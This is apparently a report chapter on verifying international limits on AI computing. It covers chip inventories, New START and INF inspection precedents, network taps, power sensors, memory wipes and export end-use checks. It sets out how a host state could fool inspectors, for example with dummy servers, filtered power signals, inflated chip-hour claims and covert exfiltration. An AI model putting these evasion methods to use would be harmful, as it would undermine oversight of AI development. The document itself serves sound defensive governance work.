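The sampling formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise a fake when they check it, and a recent American criminal case suggests they may not. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the conspirators prepared dummy servers for inspection long after the real ones had gone (Fortune, 2026). Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and reapply them to the dummies. The dummies allegedly also fooled a later audit by the US Department of Commerce. One defendant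 is also accused of posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to find nuclear warheads on satellites, shows how to allow for imperfect checks. If a check recognises a fake with probability κ, the chance that a round of checks finds no fakes is about (1 − κn/N)^d, as long as the sample is a small share of the total. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the fakes they check, they have to check about 3,000 chips instead of 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 500 fakes.

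Improving the check will usually cost less than enlarging the sample tenfold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* advises inspectors to compare the escorts' credentials with the names submitted in advance, inspect labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works. Inspectors would then use serial numbers only as a first screen, and confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and having it prove that it holds a secret key, a process called attestation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect these keys well enough against a state that possesses the chips.

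A cruder test is to time a sampled server on a known calculation, which an empty box can't perform. The inspectors would have to disconnect the server from the network first, so that it couldn't fetch the answer from a real chip elsewhere.

### Repairs, upgrades and the example of New START

Even an honest declaration goes out of date, because chips fail and operators replace them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the operator of the 50,000-chip site would replace about 225 chips a year.

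A dishonest host could report healthy chips as broken and send them to a secret site. Removing 500 chips a year this way would mean reporting more than three times the normal number of failures, which would probably attract attention. Removing 50 would be easier to hide, especially because inspectors don't know the normal failure rate precisely. The estimate of 0.45 percent a year is based on 1,056 chips, which amounts to fewer than five failures a year. A simple remedy is for inspectors to examine or destroy every chip the host writes off, which is manageable at the normal rate of 225 a year.

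Upgrades involve many more chips. If the operator replaces all its chips every four years, 12,500 leave each year and as many arrive. MIRI's draft treaty allows 90 days between updates of the chip register, and about 3,100 entries would become wrong in that time. A sample of 300 drawn just before an update would include about 18 chips that had left for innocent reasons, and inspectors would struggle to tell them from diverted ones.

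Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6-fold a year, which compounds to more than sixfold over four years. A site could therefore do far more computing without adding racks or using more electricity.

New START dealt with a changing stock by requiring a notification for each change. The United States and Russia shared a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and inspections let each side confirm the other's entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). Every missile had a unique identifier, and each side had to notify the other whenever it loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one, according to the US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. The older START I treaty had used identifiers for missiles on mobile launchers. The US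 State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines these as non-repeating production numbers that the inspected side applied with its own technology.

New START gave each side 18 inspections a year, ten for bases with deployed weapons and eight for places with only non-deployed ones, until inspections stopped in 2020. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the new treaty needed fewer because each inspection covered more and Russia had closed many of its facilities.

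Data centres could adopt the notifications easily. At the 50,000-chip site, upgrades would replace about 240 chips a week, and each replacement would need only a line or two in a shared database. The inspection quota is harder to copy. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so this one site would have about 70 times as many items to track. If 18 inspections a year had to cover 200 declared sites, inspectors would visit each site once every 11 years on average.

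Chip serial numbers are also poor identifiers if the host is determined to cheat, as the stickers in the Super Micro case suggest. Scher and Thiergart prefer a secret key, or a measurement of tiny manufacturing irregularities unique to each chip.

### Seals and cameras

Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened or moved the hardware. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide, according to the notes to MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Data centres could need many more. At one seal per rack, the 50,000-chip site would need 1,000 seals, and 23 such sites would need about as many as the IAEA has in total.

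Seals also complicate maintenance. A technician who replaces a chip, or even a fan or disk, has to break the seal on the rack, and somebody then has to confirm that nothing else has changed. Sealing only the chips would be less disruptive because the rest of the server would stay accessible, though such seals reveal tampering without preventing it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-evident chips would take one to five years to develop and introduce, and note that some versions could be fitted to existing chips.

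Data centres generally have security cameras already, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would install their own and point them at the chips to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Cameras can also show whether anyone has rewired the network between chips, which matters for some ways of monitoring workloads.

A host might block a camera or replace its pictures with false ones, and AI can now generate convincing video in real time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests several defences:

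- Each camera sits within view of another, so that any interference appears on film.
- A cryptographic certificate stored in the camera shows that the footage came from that device.
- Laser scanners create a virtual fence around the racks, as they do around some nuclear material, so that a cheat has to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

The IAEA's tamper-resistant cameras aren't commercially available, so an AI inspectorate would have to commission its own or adapt ordinary ones. It would also have to review the footage. A hundred cameras produce 2,400 hours of video a day, far more than people could watch, so software would have to pick out the moments when somebody touches a rack.

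If these methods can't give enough assurance, MIRI's draft treaty would require the host to switch the chips off. Inspectors or another approved method would then continually confirm that the chips stayed off.

### Watching the gate at Votkinsk and Magna

In portal monitoring, inspectors check everything that enters or leaves a site. If they also know what was there at the baseline inspection, they can work out what is there now. The best-known precedent is the INF Treaty, under which inspectors spent 13 years monitoring the missile factory at Votkinsk and its American counterpart, a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

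Votkinsk needed permanent monitoring because two Soviet missiles looked alike. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which the plant was still assembling. Both had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, with second stages 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively. American inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister, and they had no right to enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan railcars large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its opened canister. Magna was included mainly for reciprocity.

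Each side could station up to 30 inspectors. The first American team, 24 people under Colonel Douglas Englund, arrived on 2 July 1988. They patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and worked in pairs, with four people on each shift around the clock, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Within months, a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, employed 23 of the staff, including engineers, technicians, linguists, medical staff and chefs, though military officers remained in command. A nurse who joined in 1991 recalled working 12-hour shifts watching the traffic from the factory and living in a compound of about 2.5 acres. The inspectors had to ask permission 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and were always escorted.

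The Federation of American Scientists recounts that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left Magna each week, and that Soviet inspectors monitored every one on its way out. Only cargo as large as the first stage of an American Pershing II missile had to go to the special inspection area, where the inspectors checked it with a tape and a measuring rod.

The American X-ray scanner, CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. The inspectors had their traffic gates, television cameras and infrared sensors working by June 1989, but they couldn't finish installing the scanner until January 1990. Soviet officials then raised concerns about how it stored data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it and whether its X-rays were safe.

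On 1 March a railcar with a missile left the plant, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviets refused because they had not yet accepted the scanner as operational. The two sides agreed to leave the car in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for eight days. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were taking it away. Peterson objected, had it photographed and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets opened. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

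The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested formally to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was in use by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point for the treaty. It might have been worse if the inspectors had had only the scanner, but they could still have a canister opened. An AI inspectorate would want a similar right to open a server by hand when the host disputes a device's readings.

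Portal monitoring ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. International Information Programs, a US government information service, reported that over the 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections under the treaty, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. These totals include visits to many other sites.

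The gate of a data centre would be harder to watch than the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk. A missile fills a railcar, so the inspectors there could ignore anything much smaller. An AI chip fits in a bag, so guards would have to search people, toolboxes and rubbish as well as lorries. They would have to search in both directions, since a host might bring in undeclared chips or take out declared ones. But a data centre ships no products, so it should have less outgoing freight than a factory. Scher and Thiergart think that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if the two sides could monitor them jointly.

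### How ready these methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each method and estimated how long governments would need to design it and put it in place.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Checking the identity and number of chips | High | Less than 1 year |
| Cameras inside data centres | High | Less than 1 year |
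| Perimeter and portal monitoring | High | Less than 2 years |
| Secure identifiers built into chips | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1 to 5 years |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. It gives little indication of whether governments would agree. The estimates assume that governments would have political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and could easily find the thousands of people the work might require. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar judgement by Barnett and colleagues, who found no technological barrier to periodic inspections of data centres.

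The estimate for portal monitoring is close to the 21 months that passed at Votkinsk between the inspectors' arrival and the routine use of the scanner. Before the inspectors arrived, the two governments had ratified the treaty, which specified what the inspectors could measure.

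## Checking what the computers are being used for

Counts, seals and cameras can show that the declared chips are still in the building. Finding out what the chips are computing is a separate problem, and it is easy only when they are supposed to be idle.

### Confirming that a site is switched off

A data centre that has shut down uses very little electricity and gives off very little heat, so inspectors can check it with a meter and a walk through the computer halls, without knowing anything about the host's software. They also have to watch the power that remains. If the 100-megawatt site kept 1 megawatt for lighting, alarms and pumps, the host could divert it to 500 hidden chips, which could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks. It would be safer to disconnect the cables that feed the computer halls, seal the switches and put a meter on each feed.

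### Why a running site is harder

A chip can run a model for users one minute and train a model the next, with no visible change. An inspector could ask to see the list of jobs on an operator's screen, but the host's own software generates that list and could leave jobs out.

Most proposals deal with this by giving the two sides roles borrowed from cryptography. The host is the prover, who makes claims about its workloads and supplies evidence for them. The inspectorate is the verifier, who tests the evidence without having to trust the host's machines. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four questions:

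- Did the declared workloads run as the host described them?
- Did those workloads comply with the rules?
- Do they account for all the computing at the known sites?
- Does anyone have hidden sites, or large scattered collections of chips?

The difficulty of verification also depends on the rule being checked. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. The first would establish that the chips are used only to run permitted models for users, which would suit a pause on training. The second would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP. Training verification is technically harder but would let some training continue, and Lui warns against relying entirely on the inference-only approach.

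### Recording, sampling and recomputing

The most detailed design for a running site comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026. It assumes that the prover and verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world. For a single request from a user, the system would work as follows:

1. Inspectors have placed a network tap on every cable between a group of servers and the outside world. The tap copies all the traffic, including the user's request and the model's answer.
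2. The tap calculates a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the host stores the traffic itself. The host can no longer alter its records without being found out.
4. The host writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which workload.
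5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The host feeds this data into a secure group of computers inside its own building.
6. Those computers check that the data matches the hashes, run the declared model again on the same request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check whether the workload was allowed.
7. They release a minimal verdict to both sides.

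Recording everything and checking a small part of it keeps the cost down. It also lets the verifier recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future checks as well as present ones.

The secure computers are the most delicate part of the scheme, because they handle the host's secrets and both sides have to trust their results. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing it by using at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set receives the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. The installation might fit in three racks. The sets need different suppliers and software so that they don't share a weakness.

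The number of checks is manageable, and the odds are calculated as they are for missing chips. About 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching a host that falsifies 1 percent of its records, and about 3,000 give the same chance if it falsifies 0.1 percent, however much computing the site does. But the verifier would have to weight the sample by chip time. Otherwise, a host could hide one enormous training job among millions of short answers.

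Training is harder to check with network taps. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users on its own, and the traffic crossing its boundary is mostly text. A large training run links thousands of chips, which exchange huge volumes of numbers that mean little by themselves. The taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sit on its fastest internal cables. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of taps at the boundary below 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre. For 50,000 chips at $31,000 each, 0.01 percent of the chip cost is $155,000. Taps inside the data centre would probably need to be introduced gradually.

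For training, the host can instead save regular snapshots of the model. The verifier chooses two consecutive snapshots, reruns the training between them and checks that the result matches the second. Baker and colleagues note that nobody yet has reliable tests to detect data and code that a host has designed to pass a partial rerun.

### Accounting for the rest of the computing

Recomputation can show that the declared workloads are genuine, but the host may have run others. To rule that out, the verifier uses compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours behind the declared work with the total the site could have supplied. Power meters help to estimate that total. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on this accounting, since a company could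 otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

The method leaves a margin of error that a host can exploit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their workloads in chip-hours. It concedes that the basic version could not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but argues that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. The 50,000-chip site provides 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Six percent of that is 2.2 million chip-hours, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP at MIRI's rate. An error of this size would be tolerable under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which the unaccounted-for computing would take about 13 months to reach, but it would make MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 unenforceable, because a host could pass it in four days.

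A host could also widen the margin by claiming that its declared work runs less efficiently than it does. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed, so the host could plausibly report 80 hours for a job that needs 60 and use the other 20 for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how fast a given workload should run and how much power it should use.

### Installing and rechecking the devices

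All these schemes depend on inspectors who can get into the building. A tap on the wrong cable records nothing useful, and a host could bypass a correctly placed one by adding a second cable. Cankaya sorts the physical work into three groups:

- **Watched continuously:** the perimeter, the people who enter and the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers.
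- **Inspected at random:** the simple optical parts that direct the traffic, the sensors, any seals, and the origin of each computing device.
- **Never trusted, even after inspection:** any chip that the relying side did not make itself, and any software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify.

The design relies on simple parts because people can inspect them. A basic fibre splitter is two glass strands fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory. No comparable check exists for a chip. According to Cankaya, researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

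The system also needs guards. A cheating host has to get the results of its hidden work past the taps, perhaps by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically hold such leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leave the building. But someone could carry the same model out on a pocket-sized drive, so the taps are of little use unless guards also search people at the door.

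### Six layers of verification

Few researchers would rely on one method. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification, though they believe a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps protected records of its activity | Most detailed view of what the chip did | Unsolved security problems; existing chips may need replacing |
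| Network taps | Vetted devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster reruns samples | Can be added to existing chips | Sensors and trusted clusters still have to be built |
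| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff report | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Needs little cooperation | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

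Six fully independent layers, each with an even chance of catching a cheat, would together catch it 98 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues claim only that the layers are "largely independent", and some clearly share weak points. The taps and sensors send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, so a host that compromised the clusters could defeat two layers at once. The three layers based on people would all be less effective if the host confined a violation to a few loyal employees.

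The technical layers are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could bypass the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress, but that the other layers could offer some assurance with little preparation.

### How long the technology might take

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. Their July 2025 report found that many AI agreements can be verified without speculative technology. States could already verify agreements to pool AI resources and, to some extent, agreements to share chips or knowledge. The report expects that verifying rules on data-centre computing would take a few years of serious effort. That effort could go into special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run confidential checks. The report also found that doing research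 and policy work now would reduce the cost and security risk later.

These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. This makes the estimate of what is technically possible more credible, but the years of serious effort are no more likely to happen as a result. The two data-centre components would also have to withstand attacks by a state before anyone could rely on them.

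The UN Scientific Advisory Board seems to disagree with Harack and colleagues, since it lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". This is probably because they assume different amounts of cheating. The first method the board lists is a human audit, which it acknowledges requires some access and trust. An auditor could check a cooperative company's records this year, but checking a hostile state's records would be harder.

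Estimates for single devices are shorter. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. The processor could compare the contents of a chip's memory with the declared workload. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration version of their network tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Developing a device that two rival governments would accept in thousands of buildings would take much more work.

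### What engineers built and tested in 2026

Some of the most concrete work concerns wiping memory. A hidden training run must store its partly trained model somewhere. If the host must periodically erase everything in its machines, the run loses its progress unless the model leaves through a tapped cable. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a way to prove the erasure. The host fills its memory with data calculated from a number that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time for the host to recalculate them or fetch them from another machine. A host that answers correctly must have filled its memory with the prescribed data, leaving no room for anything else.

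Amodo first built this on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached disk. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could produce the data. The server's main processor did about 41,000 calculations in the millisecond allowed for an answer, so Amodo made reconstructing any missing value take at least 65,536. From these measurements, it estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. This estimate replaced earlier results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

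Disks take much longer to wipe than memory. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive took about 95 minutes to fill, and at that speed the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take a day. Wiping the memory alone every week would take up 0.4 percent of the host's computing time, and wiping the disks as well would take up 14 percent. The host would also have to wipe every connected machine at the same time, because otherwise it could move the model from one to another. Amodo has not yet shown this at the scale of a data centre, and network switches have memory too.

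The power sensors have produced the most striking results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a coil around the supply cable of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current drawn while the chip was idle or serving users, and the model raised an alarm when the current didn't fit either pattern. Kimpson then hid training in several ways. When training alternated with ordinary work, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

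These results partly answer Scher and Thiergart, who expected that recognising workloads from power use would be difficult against a determined state. But Kimpson chose the five disguises, whereas a state could practise its own on identical equipment until one worked. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training. The verifier therefore needs another way to know what the chip is computing while the recording is made. Inspectors could make the recording themselves, after reading the software and disconnecting the machine from the network. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest that temporary access to the host's code would help.

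A meter for the whole site would be simpler to install but easier to defeat. During training, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how a verifier might look for this rhythm in the site's total power. However, equipment between the chips and the meter can filter out a narrow band of frequencies. If that band includes the training rhythm, the signal disappears while the rest of the power reading looks normal. A host could presumably install such a filter on purpose.

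Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the secure computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one chip 28 days, or 28 chips one day. Leading models are far larger, but checking only a random sample of their work at least makes slow proofs usable. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports further progress with a system called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would still not cover chips outside the scheme.

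The complete system is still only a design. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic in the required way, and nobody has built the high-security filter that would remove hidden messages from the traffic. The April version of the tap design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover which workloads to allow or whether the host has undeclared chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US government and industry build shared test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre.

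### False alarms

A system that checks millions of workloads will produce mismatches even when everyone is honest. AI chips round numbers at every step, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can change from one machine to another, or when the same machine is handling more requests at once, so the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question.

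Cankaya's solution is to have the host record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The secure computers could then reproduce the original answer exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small model with 4 billion weights, using software that is not yet built for speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead measures how well a permitted computation predicts each answer. Better predictions leave less room to smuggle out the results of hidden work, so a small discrepancy need not count as a failure.

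Some mismatches will remain. If inspectorates ran a million checks a day and one in a million failed because of a software bug or a cosmic ray, they would have about one new suspected violation a day. Cankaya treats a missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the host, but a rerun that gives a different answer only opens an investigation. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate, because a host that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction can cheat with little risk, and the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as cheating.

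Scale is a worse problem for the power sensors. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate, monitors on all 50,000 chips would raise about 5,700 an hour. One alarm is too little data to fix the rate precisely, but inspectors clearly couldn't investigate every alarm. They could respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as they would in a large training run, so they would miss a run on a few dozen chips among the false alarms.

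### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue that where verification technology is immature, more physical access can often substitute for it. This is true when the rule concerns something physical. Inspectors with ordinary tools can confirm that a hall has no power, that a group of servers has no outside connection, or that nobody has moved a network tap. But they can't see what a chip is computing, and adding more inspectors doesn't help. A chip can also change its workload in seconds, too fast for inspectors to keep up.

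Inspectors would learn more if they had access to the host's code, because they could read a program before it starts and watch an engineer launch it. But they would also see some of the company's most valuable secrets. And they would still need taps, recomputation or trustworthy chips for some assurance that the program they had read was the one running.

The best case for Scher and Thiergart's claim is a rule that inspectors could enforce without reading any code, by checking cables and the devices that limit their capacity. They propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a very slow connection to the outside. A slow connection is enough for text. A group producing 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each would need about 3 megabits per second, so inspectors might allow 10. Training a model with a trillion weights across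 several groups would require each group to send out updates of about two terabytes. At 10 megabits per second, a single exchange would take more than 18 days, and a training run needs thousands of them.

The 50,000-chip site would have about 390 such groups, and its owner could no longer use it for any large training run, including permitted ones. A cheat might also compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would have to fall as training methods improve. The limit would also hinder a run spread over many buildings, provided that inspectors had restricted the connections at all of them. Harack and colleagues would extend monitoring to small data centres because of such runs.

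Slow connections between groups don't hinder a run that fits inside one group. At MIRI's rate, a group of 128 H100s would take about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but three months to reach 10^24. To check compliance with a limit as low as MIRI's, inspectors would need smaller groups or some way to see what each group was computing.

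## Confirming where exported chips are

An American export licence names a place and a user, but the buyer can later resell the chips or ship them to another country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on someone being able to confirm the end use after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. The buyer may never have met an inspector, unlike the host of a declared data centre.

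Recent criminal cases suggest that diversion happens on a large scale. The defendants in the Super Micro case, who allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers, are accused of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), by the bureau's enforcement chief, also cites AI chip smuggling cases in Texas and Florida.

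In December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Shao allegedly acted on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). These are allegations, and they cover only schemes that investigators noticed. But Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

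### How an American end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit by export control officials to confirm that goods are where, and with whom, the licence says. BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and many more after shipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, describes five steps:

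1. **Selection.** A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers, and submits proposed checks for approval.
2. **Scheduling.** The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, arranges the visit with the embassy and the host government.
3. **Inspection.** The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence of how the buyer uses them.
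4. **Documentation.** Within five days, the specialist records the results and recommends a rating, which a supervisor reviews.
5. **Follow-up.** If the result is bad, the specialist puts the firms involved on a watch list and may open an investigation.

A check can end in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer had disappeared or wouldn't let the officer in.

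The visit needs the host government's consent because an American officer has no power to enter a building in Kuala Lumpur, and an American judge can't issue a warrant to search it. If the government or the company refuses, the officer can only report the check as unverified. The specialist then nominates the firm for the Unverified List, which makes it harder for it to buy American goods. That is a serious threat to a company that wants more chips, but a smuggler who already has them can abandon the front company and start another. Advance notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

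Where an American company runs the data centre, the US government can also demand records from the operator in the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects.

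### How many checks BIS makes, and what they find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers based at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent, or some 1,620. According to the findings of a House bill on congress.wiki, there were only 11 of these officers in 2025, which works out at almost 150 checks each. By July 2026 the bureau had 25, and its head asked Congress to pay for 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

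These totals cover controlled goods of every kind, and the bureau's annual report gives no separate figure for AI chips. A second audit, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), reports that in fiscal year 2024 BIS selected 174 of almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,300. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need a check. The figures exclude Southeast Asia, where the Super Micro servers allegedly changed hands.

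BIS selected 642 checks in China and Hong Kong over five years. Of these, 99 remained open in its records, including 23 that officers had not carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese firms with bad results on the watch list, so the firms escaped extra scrutiny when they next tried to buy American goods.

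According to the audit on Russia and Belarus, officers made 676 related checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 80 percent favorable, 6 percent unfavorable and 14 percent unverified, so checks were more than twice as likely to end without an answer as to find signs of a violation.

Because BIS makes so few visits, its choice of which buyers to visit matters a great deal. The same audit found that specialists picked targets by searching spreadsheets by hand, each in their own way. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years. Most did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines, and none had carried out a risk assessment.

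The best-documented result for AI chips is a failure in the Super Micro case, where dummy servers allegedly passed an audit. A favorable rating may therefore mean only that the officer saw convincing boxes with the right labels.

### Measuring distance by the time a reply takes

Location verification by signal delay lets an inspectorate check a chip's whereabouts without a visit. It works as follows:

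1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the reply.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

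Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in glass fibre. For a reply that takes 2 milliseconds, the calculation gives:

- At the speed of light: 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres
- Through fibre: 200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres

The chip is probably within 200 kilometres, because most internet traffic travels through fibre. But a cheat could build a microwave link, which carries signals through the air at almost the full speed of light, so 300 kilometres is the safer limit.

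A host can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is nearby, while a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. Suppose an honest chip and its network equipment take 0.5 milliseconds to process the challenge, and the cable is one and a half times as long as the straight-line distance. The chip then has to be within about 100 kilometres of the server to answer within 2 milliseconds. An inspectorate that wanted limits this tight would need trusted servers near most of the world's large data centres.

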